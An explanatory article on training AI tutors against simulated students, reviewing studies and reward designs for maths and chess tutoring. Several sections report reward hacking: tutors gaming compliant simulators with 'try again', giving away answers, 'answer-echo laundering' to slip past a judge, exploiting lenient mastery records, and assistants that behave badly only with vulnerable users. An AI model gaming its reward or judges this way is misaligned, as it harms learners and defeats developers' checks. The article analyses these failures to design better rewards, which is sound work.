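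Nobody knows what a real student would score on responsiveness. The chess and maths records don't show how people reacted to guidance, because a language model wrote the guidance afterwards. Yang and colleagues therefore compare the simulator's second attempt with the correct response, and leave what the real person would have done to future studies. A simulator could score 0.91 because it is realistic or because it is much too easy to teach.

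### The chess tutor

Each training episode is a lesson of one message. The tutor, an 8-billion-parameter model that can read images, sees a chess position and a bad move that a real player made there. It writes some guidance, the simulated student reads it and chooses a new move, and Stockfish's evaluations show how much better the new move is. Yang and colleagues measure the improvement in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, limit it to 1,500 in either direction, and convert it to a score:

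q = tanh(improvement / 500)

An improvement worth two pawns scores 0.38, one worth five scores 0.76, and one worth fifteen scores almost 1. This conversion keeps a few very large improvements from dominating the training.

The researchers began with a tutor they had fine-tuned on written chess guidance. They used GRPO to train one copy with GPT-5.4 prompted to play the student and another with StudentSim. Eight competitive chess players then rated messages from all three tutors without knowing which tutor had written them, producing 74 sets of ratings for 30 positions. A message counted as accurate if it contained no seriously misleading statement.

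| Tutor | Accurate messages | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The accuracy figures correspond to 56, 53 and 67 of the 74 ratings. Chance could easily explain the difference of three between the first two tutors, so this is weak evidence that training with GPT-5.4 made the tutor less accurate. The drop was larger in the three strongest players' ratings, from 70.0% to 56.7%, but that was a difference of only four ratings out of 30. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the StudentSim tutor's lead of 14 ratings over the GPT-5.4 tutor, even though several players often judged the same position.

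### More than a change of student

The StudentSim reward contained two scoring parts that the GPT-5.4 reward lacked. One estimates the probability p that the tutor's message is written in a Socratic style. The other estimates how far the message misdescribes the board, for example by mentioning a piece that isn't there. If m is a weighted average of the probabilities of six such errors, the whole reward is

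r = q × e^(−2(1 − p)) × e^(−3m)

Suppose a message leads to an improvement of five pawns and describes the board perfectly. It earns 0.62 if the style classifier is 90% sure that it is Socratic, but only 0.13 if the classifier is 10% sure. Under the GPT-5.4 reward it would earn 0.76 either way. (The multiplication has an odd side effect. If the student's new move is worse than the old one, q is negative, and a message that misdescribes the board loses less than an accurate one.)

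These parts correspond closely to accuracy and personalisation, two of the three things that the chess players rated. The players judged accuracy directly and judged personalisation by imagining a student who prefers Socratic teaching. The StudentSim tutor did much better on both ratings. Neither scoring part directly targets the third, quality of guidance, on which the StudentSim tutor led the GPT-5.4 tutor by only 0.23 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.16, so the lead could well be due to chance.

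Yang and colleagues argue that the trained simulator still deserves the credit, because both extra parts are simple classifiers that read its internal representations, and OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to GPT-5.4's. This is a fair argument for open models but a weak one for realistic students. The classifiers use the tutor's message but not the student's reply, so StudentSim could have run them while GPT-5.4 played the student. The classifier for board errors also learned what counts as an error from a rule-based chess checker and GPT-5.4's own labels, not from students' records.

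Yang and colleagues do not report results for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 and both classifiers, or for one trained with StudentSim and neither classifier. Either would have shown how much the simulated student mattered.

### The readier student

The experiment also seems to count against blaming compliance for bad tutors, because the student that responded more readily to guidance trained the better tutor. StudentSim gave the right response to chess guidance 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4.

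GPT-5.4 followed the tutor's guidance but often failed to work out the correct move from hints. When the guidance stated the move, GPT-5.4 played it 97% of the time and StudentSim almost 100%. When the tutor only asked leading questions, GPT-5.4 found the move 52% of the time and StudentSim 76%. In one example, a player had pushed a pawn instead of giving check with the queen. The tutor's questions pointed towards a queen check from the left side of the board without naming the square. GPT-5.4 dropped the pawn move at once and gave check with the queen, but from the right side.

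That weakness changes how much the tutor gains by giving the answer away. Stating the move instead of asking about it raises the chance of success by 45 percentage points with GPT-5.4, but by only 23 points with StudentSim. The GPT-5.4 reward did not penalise stating the move, so that tutor had a strong incentive to stop asking questions. This is consistent with its drop in personalisation from 2.80 to 2.42, though Yang and colleagues don't report how often each tutor stated the move.

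Chess also limits the problems a compliant student can cause. Maia2, which can't read guidance, chose the best move in 27% of the test positions, so a student has to get most of its improvement from the tutor. If the tutor recommends a bad move and the student plays it, the tutor gets a bad score. With a compliant student, the reward is therefore a reasonable test of the tutor's chess advice, though still not of its teaching.

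A reward that works in chess may work much less well in school maths, where a simulated student can solve the problem again regardless of what the tutor says. Qwen3-4B usually did this in the feedback test by Do and colleagues, and StudentSim is built on a version of that model.

### Changing only the simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison for general-purpose assistants in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained several copies of a small Qwen assistant, each with a different simulated user. Each copy held conversations of up to five exchanges with a user who wanted help with a task such as rewriting a text, and two judge models scored the conversations. Everything else, including the judges, instructions and training method, stayed the same.

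The researchers built four simulated users from one 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest was prompted to role-play a user who was vague, made little effort and occasionally made mistakes. The second had the same prompt but opened with a real person's first message. The third also received a random persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fourth was fine-tuned, like UserLM, on real people's messages to ChatGPT, and it also opened with a real message.

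Suh and colleagues tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. The assistant writes the next reply, and three judge models not used in training check it against about 11 requirements.

| Simulated user in training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-playing | 55.4% | 53.6% |
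| Role-playing, real opening message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-playing, real opening message and persona | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with an assistant's help. For at least five turns, each participant chose between replies from two unnamed assistants, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so participants showed no detectable preference between the two. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-playing simulator, and both confidence intervals were above 50%.

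This is the best evidence so far that the choice of simulator affects how well a trained model serves real people. The effect is modest, since the better assistant still lost about two in five comparisons. The comparisons measured what people preferred to read, and some participants just wanted something shorter.

The advantage also depended on the task. On WildBench's creative writing tasks, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained with the simplest role-player. In editing, the difference was 10.2 points. The two assistants showed no statistically significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that this is because such tasks have a correct answer, so success depends mostly on the assistant's ability to solve the problem.

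That result may be less discouraging for maths tutors, because their job is to respond to what a particular pupil has said, which is perhaps more like helping someone edit an essay than solving a maths problem. The finding does suggest that a realistic simulator won't make a tutor any better at maths, and a tutor needs to be able to do the maths to diagnose a pupil's mistakes.

### Bigger role-players and unfamiliar users

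Suh and colleagues found that using a stronger model in their best role-playing simulator made no significant difference to how well the trained assistants performed. Assistants trained with the original simulator won 61.3% of comparisons with the untrained assistant. The figure was 60.0% with a newer model of the same size and 63.3% with one more than twice as large. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator did improve the assistants. They won 67.9% of comparisons when it had 7 billion parameters, 68.4% at 14 billion and 75.0% at 32 billion, so almost all of the gain came from the last increase.

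Their explanation is that a larger role-playing model writes more fluently but no more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model imitates its examples better. If tutoring works the same way, developers can't expect newer models to make their simulated students more realistic unless they also collect records of real pupils.

Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulated users that weren't used in its training. The scores below are the judges' ratings from 0 to 100. The last row uses another fine-tuned simulator, trained on separate conversations with different assistants.

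| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-player | With real opening | With opening and persona | With fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Opening and persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other chats | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

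The two assistants score almost ten points apart when tested with the fine-tuned users, but 88.5 and 88.7 when tested with the simplest role-player. A developer who tested only with that role-player would conclude that the choice of simulator made no difference. Simulated tests of tutors could hide a similar gap, since researchers often test a tutor with the kind of student that trained it.

A higher score in simulated tests doesn't always mean that real people will prefer an assistant. In the table, the assistant trained with the simplest role-player scored 12 points more than the untrained one even when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, yet real people didn't prefer it. One likely reason is that the tasks were different. Another is that the judge models that produced these scores had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to give responses they score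 highly. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator can't detect this, though it can show whether an assistant depends on the habits of the simulator it trained with.

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user. It wrote the next reply in real, recorded conversations, and the same judges scored each reply. On WildBench it met 61.0% of the requirements, compared with 61.5% for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench favours training on recorded conversations because it also tests single replies to them. In full conversations with the five simulated users, the simulator-trained assistant scored between 0.9 and 2.2 points higher. Much of the benefit of a realistic simulator may therefore come from exposure to what real people write, which transcripts also provide.

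A fine-tuned simulator learns how people reacted to the assistants in its training records, but the new assistant trained against it gradually starts to behave differently from them. Suh and colleagues warn that the simulator may then react unrealistically and that the new assistant may learn to exploit this. A simulated pupil trained on chats with human tutors would have the same problem once the AI tutor did things that no human tutor in those chats had done.

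### Is compliance the fault, or the starting state?

Researchers give two accounts of what is wrong with simulated students. Do and colleagues say the problem is that the student is ready to change its answer after any correction. Yang and colleagues want a student that starts with a real person's mistakes and then responds well to guidance. They consider a student that ignores guidance useless for training, and they say the usual role-playing simulator fails because it doesn't start with a real person's mistakes.

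These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Responsiveness measures only how often a student flips its answer after good guidance. Unlike the Selective Flip Score, it can't distinguish a student that needed the guidance from one that would have changed its answer after any correction. Yang and colleagues didn't test misdirected guidance, so nobody knows which kind of student StudentSim resembles.

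Their chess experiment doesn't test whether the starting state matters either. Every episode began with a bad move that a real player had made, whichever model then played the student, so both tutors trained on equally authentic mistakes. The reward used the pooled version of StudentSim, which imitates players in general, so training didn't use the ability to imitate one particular person.

The experiment with general assistants comes closer. Giving the role-player a real opening message produced an assistant that beat the previous one in 55.2% of comparisons on WildBench. Adding personas, some of them impatient or distracted, brought no significant further gain (51.0%). Replacing the role-player's later messages with those of the fine-tuned simulator brought a larger gain (58.5%). Both the opening message and the later ones seem to matter, and telling a model to be less cooperative is a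 poor substitute for either. But the fine-tuned simulator also wrote messages of more realistic length and was far better at ending a conversation when a person would have, so the experiment can't show how much of its advantage came from being less compliant.

In tutoring, a simulated student's starting state includes what it knows as well as its first answer. A student that answers 82 − 25 with 63 even though it knows how to borrow has a realistic first answer but the wrong state of knowledge. Yang and colleagues' measure of behavioural fidelity checks only the answer. The student's hidden knowledge becomes apparent later, when it accepts correction suspiciously easily. Re-solving is then mainly a fault in the starting state, even though it looks like compliance.

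Simulating a pupil's knowledge accurately wouldn't remove every kind of compliance. A simulated pupil that couldn't borrow in subtraction might still thank the tutor, claim to understand and copy the answer. Adak and colleagues distinguish behavioural fidelity from interventional fidelity, which is whether the simulated learner changes as a real one would in response to different tutor actions. A good simulator needs both, and responsiveness measures only part of interventional fidelity.

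An experiment could separate the two accounts by training tutors with four simulated students. Two would lack the knowledge that their mistake suggests they lack, and two would secretly have it. In each pair, one would be as agreeable as a real pupil and the other much more agreeable. The scoring would have to be identical for all four. Real pupils would then work with each tutor and take a test on new problems without help.

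### How rarely anyone measures learning

Researchers usually leave out that final step. In their October 2026 survey, Adak and colleagues sorted 88 studies of AI tutoring by the strongest claim about learners that each could support.

| Strongest evidence in the study | Studies |
|---|---|
| A component works, or single responses are sound | 12 |
| The teaching is of good quality | 49 |
| The tutor affects success on the task or the course of the conversation | 17 |
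| People learned something | 9 |
| People retained it later or applied it to new material | 1 |

Adak and colleagues stress that finding 10 studies in the last two rows doesn't mean the rest failed, since many of the 88 were about other things, such as how to estimate what a student knows. But even among the 34 that reported some later effect on learners or their work, only 10 measured learning in people. At least seven of those 10 didn't use a simulated student, so most of what is known about learning from AI tutors comes from tutors built without one.

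The survey covers work up to the end of August 2026, so it leaves out StudentSim. The chess players' ratings would put StudentSim among the studies that show good teaching rather than learning, because the study didn't test anyone's chess before and after. Good ratings don't guarantee learning. Adak and colleagues cite Ruffle&Riley, a conversational tutor that students found more engaging than reading but that gave them no significant advantage in short-term learning.

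They also describe a stronger kind of test, a five-month high school trial by Chung and colleagues. A policy trained with reinforcement learning chose each student's practice problems alongside an AI tutor. Those students did better on a final exam taken without help than students who received the problems in a fixed order. But the trained policy only chose the problems, so the result doesn't show how to train what a tutor says.

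## Making the reward harder to win through compliance

A five-month school trial is too long to fit inside a training loop, so developers mostly try to fix the simulated student or the test it takes, and only occasionally check the tutor with real pupils. Several of these fixes partly work, but a tutor could get round all of them.

### Training the student to hold out

After their feedback test, Do, Sonkar and Sachan tried to train better simulated students. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* describes three stages of training for two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

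The first stage used examples written by GPT-4o-mini. For each wrong answer and each kind of feedback, it wrote three replies like those a faithful student would give, so that only targeted feedback led to the right answer. It also checked the replies and threw out those that didn't fit, leaving about 7,100 examples for Malrule and 6,000 for Eedi.

The second stage used DPO. Each pair contrasted a suitable reply with an unsuitable one that the student had produced after the first stage. In the unsuitable reply, the student typically switched to the correct answer even though the tutor had misdiagnosed its mistake.

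The third stage used GRPO. After targeted feedback the student earns +1 for a flip and −1 for anything else. After the other two kinds it earns −0.5 for a flip and +0.5 for anything else. Its average reward for each kind of feedback is therefore

- targeted: F_T − (1 − F_T) = 2F_T − 1
- misaligned: −0.5F_M + 0.5(1 − F_M) = 0.5 − F_M
- generic: 0.5 − F_G

If the three kinds are equally common, the overall average is

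⅓(2F_T − 1 + 0.5 − F_M + 0.5 − F_G) = ⅔[F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)] = ⅔ SFS

Neither blind obedience nor blind stubbornness therefore pays, since each gives an SFS of zero.

However, GRPO may upset this balance. It divides rewards by their spread within a group of replies, and since all the replies in a group respond to the same feedback, this cancels the difference between 1 and 0.5. A flip after "try again" then counts as much as a flip after a good explanation. The reward penalizes flips for two of the three kinds of feedback, so training would lean towards stubbornness. Do and colleagues used standard GRPO settings, which normally include this division, but their results show no obvious sign of this. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, GRPO raised F_T while F_M stayed level or fell.

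Most of the improvement came from the first stage. SFS started between 0 and 0.14, and this stage raised it by 0.555 for Qwen3-4B and 0.447 for Llama on Malrule, and by 0.250 and 0.090 respectively on Eedi. DPO added little, and GRPO added somewhat more. The exception was Llama on Eedi, where the student flipped more often after both the right and the wrong diagnosis. Eedi's misconceptions are more alike, so a weak model may find them harder to tell apart.

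Students trained on one dataset also kept substantial gains on the other, so they hadn't just memorised particular mistakes. But GPT-OSS-120B wrote the feedback for both datasets following the same instructions, so the result doesn't show how the students would respond to a tutor that writes differently.

A higher SFS also doesn't necessarily mean a better reward for tutors, because that reward depends on F_T − F_M. After the first stage, the students almost never flipped when told "try again", and that alone raises SFS even if a wrong diagnosis works as well as the right one.

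Even a student with a large gap between F_T and F_M has weaknesses a tutor could exploit. The tutor could list every common subtraction mistake in one message, so that one was bound to be right. It could also keep guessing, since if each wrong diagnosis has an independent 10% chance of working, at least one of eight will work 57% of the time. Do and colleagues trained their students on a single round of feedback and didn't train a tutor against them, so nobody knows which of these tricks would work.

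### Keeping the student's knowledge in a separate record

A language model can borrow in subtraction even when it is prompted to play a student who can't. Chang and colleagues try to address this in PEARL by keeping a record, outside the conversation, of what the simulated student knows. A language model lists the pieces of knowledge that a problem requires, and fixed rules link each piece to the ones it depends on. For 82 − 25, the list might contain place value, single-digit subtraction and borrowing, and a student could start with the first two but not the third. Each student also has a profile of five traits: activeness, perseverance, comprehension, expression and attention.

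At each turn, one step uses the record and the profile to choose what the student will do, such as attempt the problem, ask for help or drift off. A second step writes the reply, a consistency check revises it to fit that choice, and an update changes the record of what the student has mastered. As described, the check compares the reply with the planned behaviour, not with what the student knows. A student that attempts the problem as planned could therefore pass the check even if it borrows without having learned how.

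In one test of the simulator, Chang and colleagues showed experts the pupil's actual reply and a simulated one at each of 1,000 points in real Eedi chats. The experts identified the real reply 61.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With two older prompted simulators, MathDial's and SocraticLM's, they identified it 63.3% and 65.3% of the time. With 1,000 judgements per simulator, each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the lead over MathDial's simulator could be chance.

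Gemini-3.1-Pro's labels for the students' replies are more relevant to compliance. PEARL's student took up the tutor's feedback in 47.0% of its replies, compared with 59.3% for MathDial's and 62.7% for SocraticLM's. It showed frustration or disengagement in 2.9% of its replies, while the other two never did. PEARL's student is evidently less compliant than the other two, but Chang and colleagues give no matching figures for real pupils, so 47.0% could be too high or too low.

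The effect on the tutor looks modest. When the researchers fine-tuned the tutor on dialogues with PEARL's student instead of SocraticLM's, their judge's average rating rose from 79.4 to 81.5. They didn't repeat the reinforcement learning with a different student.

Much depends on what decides that the student has learned something. The update uses the problem, the conversation, the current record, the tutor's message and the student's reply. Chang and colleagues run the simulator on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same model the tutor started from, without any special training, so presumably a general-purpose chat model judges whether the lesson worked. If the student re-solves 82 − 25, the update may take the correct answer as evidence of learning and mark borrowing as mastered, a mistake that would then stay in the record permanently.

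A tutor could exploit a lenient update rule without the student's help. It might learn that any message containing "borrow a ten from the next column" raises the student's recorded mastery, however badly the message explains the idea. AdaTutor's stricter rule, which leaves the record unchanged after a bare answer or a request to retry, prevents some of these exploits. But AdaTutor updates the record before the student replies, so it has to assume that the student understood a relevant explanation.

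Duan and colleagues have a better source for the starting state. They set a simulated pupil's mastery of each skill to the share of past questions on it that the real pupil answered correctly. These estimates are rough because each profile draws on only the last eight questions and three chats. The update also depends on how often an explanation of borrowing works on a pupil who can't borrow, which these estimates can't show and which can only be measured with real pupils.

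### A new problem without the tutor's words

Another remedy changes the test instead of the simulated student. Macina and colleagues give the student a new problem and hide the tutor's messages. A judge model also checks the original conversation, and if it detects that the tutor said something false or gave away the solution, the dialogue scores −0.2 regardless of how much the student gained.

To see what each part contributed, they trained a 4-billion-parameter tutor four times and gave all four versions the same final test.

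| Training reward | Gain on the new problem | Dialogues with the solution handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.25 | 31% |
| No penalties from the judge | 0.23 | 61% |
| Student tested on the tutored problem | 0.23 | 47% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% |

The last figure looks better than it is, because 27% of the tutor's messages in that version reached the student empty, and an empty message can't give anything away. Each version was also trained only once. Even so, the gains are almost identical while the tutors behave very differently, so a developer watching only the score would have no reason to prefer the first tutor to the second.

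Much of the gain seems to come from the student's own attempts. Two older tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of dialogues still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors achieve gains with messages that had no content. A developer could measure the gain that occurs without teaching by running a dummy tutor that only says "go on". Subtracting the dummy's result for each problem would show how much of the score teaching could account for. It wouldn't change what the tutor learns, because GRPO already compares dialogues about the same problem.

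Hiding the tutor's words creates a new loophole. Tutors told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so the answer still appeared in the student's message. The researchers call this "answer-echo laundering", and their judge now rejects tutors who ask students to repeat what the tutor has just supplied. A compliant student makes this easier because it will write whatever the tutor requests. The student's prompt still includes the statement that it is best to collaborate with the teacher.

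The new problem must also be one where the misconception gives a wrong answer, such as 71 − 38 after a lesson on 82 − 25. Even such a problem wouldn't expose a re-solving student, which can do both subtractions because the underlying model could always borrow.

Stricter rules against telling can even make the reward depend more on re-solving. In *Beyond Direct Answering*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested science tutors with a simulated child played by Qwen-plus. A dialogue succeeded only if the child stated the target concept within four rounds and the tutor never used any of the concept's key terms. The best tutor succeeded on 19 of 30 questions. When asked why plants need sunlight, it told the child to imagine a plant left in the dark for a week and asked what sunlight might give the plant.

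That is a good question to ask a child, but a child who has never heard the word "photosynthesis" can't answer with it, whereas Qwen-plus can. The rule requires the term to come from the child, so a simulator that really lacked the vocabulary would fail every time, even with the best tutor. The measure therefore favours tutors that get a model to produce terms it could already use.

Wang and colleagues also trained a tutor that lost points for each new key term it used. With this penalty, the tutor succeeded on 13 questions instead of 19 and leaked terms in seven dialogues instead of four. They think the penalty suppressed useful scientific vocabulary and worked against the reward for engaging language. With 30 questions, the difference could partly be luck, but penalising a behaviour evidently doesn't guarantee less of it.

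### Why the student can't take a test next week

A delayed test doesn't work for a model whose weights never change, though it is the usual way to find out whether a person has learned something.

Suppose the simulated student gets 71 − 38 right today. If the developer asks again next week with the lesson still in its input, its chance of success is exactly the same, because the model hasn't changed. If the developer removes the lesson, the model is back where it started. People can keep some understanding after their memory of a conversation fades, whereas the frozen model has either the whole conversation or none of it.

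Developers could imitate a delay between the lesson and the test by inserting unrelated conversation, but this mainly measures how well the model finds older text among newer text. They could instead keep only a summary written by the simulated student, which tests its notes. They could also make the mastery record decay over time, but then the tutor is trained against the designer's assumption about forgetting.

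Leaving forgetting out of a simulated student is also an assumption. Hallmark (2026), in *PedagoReLearn*, trained a simple program to choose between teaching, quizzing and reviewing for a simulated learner whose mastery never fell. The program chose quizzes 36% to 39% of the time and reviews about 30% of the time, compared with a third each in an even split. This small shift away from reviews makes sense, since a learner who forgets nothing has little use for them.

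Basing the reward on a single short lesson distorts teaching in a similar way. Macina and colleagues found that training raised the share of their tutor's moves that asked for a justification from 9.0% to 21.8%, and that the tutor stopped setting independent work. Practising alone helps a pupil over several problems, but the reward covered only one. Testing the simulated student after a series of lessons would give the tutor an incentive to let it work alone, even if it didn't forget material as a real pupil would.

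*Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students* uses simulated students that do change. They are built on the Apprentice Learner architecture and learn from a tutor's examples and feedback, so they could take a later test without access to the lesson. But they don't offer the free conversation that a language tutor needs to practise. Fine-tuning a copy of the student on each lesson would come closer to what the tutor needs, but it would add a small training run to every dialogue, and nobody knows whether a model updated this way learns or forgets anything like a pupil.

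### Several students at once

A tutor that learns one student's quirks may do badly with another, so Macina and colleagues recommend training with a varied group of students. The idea predates language-model tutors. In 2017, Doroudi and colleagues proposed a *Robust Evaluation Matrix* for comparing teaching policies before an expensive experiment. Each row is a policy and each column is a different model of the student. A policy that does well in only one column probably depends on that model's assumptions.

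Here is a small matrix built from the earlier example with a penalty per word. Qwen3-4B changes its answer after almost anything the tutor says, while the invented student usually changes its answer only after the tutor correctly diagnoses the mistake.

| Tutor | Qwen3-4B | Invented student | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always diagnoses correctly | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Says "try again" | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

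With Qwen3-4B alone, "try again" wins. Adding the second student reverses the order, whether the developer looks at the average or the lowest score.

A mixture of simulated students is less reliable for training than for evaluation. GRPO compares dialogues within a group, and each group would normally have a single student. It also divides each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards. In groups split evenly between the two tutoring styles, this gives "try again" an average advantage about 1.1 higher than diagnosis with Qwen3-4B, while diagnosis leads by about 1.2 with the invented student. These leads nearly cancel, so a tutor that spent half its time with each student would have little incentive to diagnose. Without the division, "try again" would lead by only 0.03 with Qwen3-4B and diagnosis by 0.55 with the invented student, so the mixture would clearly favor diagnosis.

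PEARL partly addresses this problem by rounding the judge's scores to one of five values, which removes small differences before they are enlarged. But it applies its penalty for long dialogues after the rounding, so small differences in length still affect the reward.

The simulated students also have to differ in what they know, as well as in how they behave. Chang and colleagues tested PEARL with its own simulated student and the two older ones, and it beat its starting model by 13.3, 11.0 and 14.9 points. This is fair evidence that the tutor doesn't depend on one student's manner. But the judge that supplied the training reward also scored all three tests, so if the tutor had learned to exploit a weakness in that judge, its score would have risen in each test. The results could also agree because the students share the same knowledge. If all three already knew how to borrow in subtraction,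 they would respond similarly to a tutor that never explained it.

A tutor trained on a varied group of simulated students can still learn to treat them differently. The assistants that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval learned to recognise vulnerable users and behaved badly only with them. A developer should therefore check the results for each type of student separately, to see whether the tutor still diagnoses students who seem eager to agree.

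### Going back to real pupils

Researchers can use records of real pupils as a step between simulation and a live trial. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) learns teaching policies from past records without a simulated student. If the old system gave a hint to a random tenth of pupils, an evaluator can estimate the effect of always giving it by using only those pupils' results and counting each pupil ten times.

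The method works less well the further a new policy departs from the old one, because fewer records apply. If a tutor writes its own messages, there may be no applicable records, since no earlier tutor wrote the same sentence at the same point. A developer can use records to choose between prepared hints, or between broad types of message such as explaining and asking, but not to judge the wording of a conversation. The records also contain no examples of tricks that only the new tutor has learned.

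*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) first evaluates its feedback policies on held-out practice sessions, then tries the chosen policy in live experiments in which only some pupils get it.

Live checks with real pupils can't replace the simulated student during training. A trial needs about 385 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% on a test, and that compares only two versions of the tutor. But a developer could run a trial after every major round of training, and stop training if the simulated gains keep growing while the pupils' results don't. Pupils should take the test some days later, without help, on problems where the old misconception gives a wrong answer. Asking them whether they understood would bring back the self-reports that the check is meant to replace.

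Developers can also use the conversations to retrain the simulator on pupils' reactions to the new tutor. A tutor can still go wrong between trials. And if a developer tries twenty versions on the same small test and keeps the best, that version may have scored highest by chance.

### When the student won't budge

Making simulated students less compliant could produce students who never change their answers. Suppose a student flips 3% of the time after the right diagnosis and 1% after the wrong one. A correct diagnosis then adds only 0.02 points to the average reward, about as little as with Qwen3-4B. If the tutor diagnoses correctly in all eight dialogues of a group, all eight still fail 78% of the time, and the tutor learns nothing from the outcome.

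When the reward is harder to win, side rewards again dominate what the tutor learns. With a penalty of 0.001 points per word, a 60-word diagnosis loses 0.06 points and earns 0.03 on average, so the tutor scores higher by ending the lesson at once. Without a length penalty, it might learn to press the student harder. If the student is told to hold out until the tutor has tried several times, the tutor can earn the reward by repeating itself. The tutor also has more incentive to give the answer away, as it does whenever hints rarely work.

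When preparing preference pairs, Do and colleagues reduced the examples of misaligned feedback to the number of targeted ones, so that the student wouldn't just learn to reject corrections. Their ideal student still never gives the right answer after "try again", though many real pupils who have made a careless slip would. A group of simulated pupils should therefore include some who have made such slips, in roughly the proportion found in a real class.

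Simulated students should also be able to leave the conversation. The prompts in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* let the student leave if it believes it has solved the problem and needs no more help, but not if it is bored or fed up. Adding that option would reduce the tutor's reward for pressing harder, but a student that left too readily would teach the tutor to keep students happy and avoid difficult questions.

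### Testing a student on 82 − 25

A developer can look for both faults before training a tutor. The simulated student should run with the same prompt and settings that training will use. It starts with the answer 63 and receives one of four messages:

- **No correction:** "What did you get for 82 − 25?"
- **Generic:** "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"
- **Misaligned:** a reminder to line up the columns.
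- **Targeted:** an explanation of why the digits in a column can't change places, without the answer.

Two hundred runs of each are enough to detect the differences that matter. These results are invented to show what to look for. Each figure is the share of runs that end with 57.

| Message | Re-solving student | Usable student | Stubborn student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40% | 2% | 0% |
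| Generic | 92% | 10% | 1% |
| Misaligned | 93% | 15% | 1% |
| Targeted | 94% | 60% | 4% |

The right diagnosis raises the flip rate by 0.01 with the first student, 0.45 with the second and 0.03 with the third. With 200 runs per message, the standard errors of these differences are about 0.02, 0.04 and 0.02, so diagnosis clearly increases the reward only with the second student. The developer should then compare targeted with generic feedback, including every other part of the reward. If the targeted explanation is 50 words longer and each word lowers the reward by 0.001, the explanation has to raise the flip rate by more than 0.05. It raises the rate by 0.50 with the second student but only by 0.02 and 0.03 with the other two, so both would train the tutor to say "try again".

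Next, the student should try 71 − 38 and 68 − 25. Before any teaching, a student with the faulty rule gets 47 and 43. If it answers 33 to the first problem at this stage, it already knew how to borrow. If it gets the second wrong, the prompt has made it bad at subtraction in general. After the targeted explanation, it should answer 33 to the first problem much more often and still answer 43 to the second.

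The developer should also send "try again" eight times in a row, the most a tutor can send in a 16-turn dialogue. If 10% of real pupils flip after one such message, it's probably because one in ten notices the mistake, and asking the rest again would change little. A simulated student with the same flip rate may have a 10% chance of flipping each time, which gives it a 57% chance of flipping at least once over eight messages. The tutor could then do nearly as well by repeating "try again" as by making one correct diagnosis.

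Finally, after the reminder about columns, the tutor can ask "Does that make sense now?" and have the student try 71 − 38 again. The developer counts how often the simulated student says yes but still writes 47. Some false agreement is realistic, but if it happens in nearly every run, no part of the reward should depend on the student's claims to understand. The developer could replace the invented percentages with real ones by giving the same messages and problems to a few dozen pupils who reliably make this mistake.
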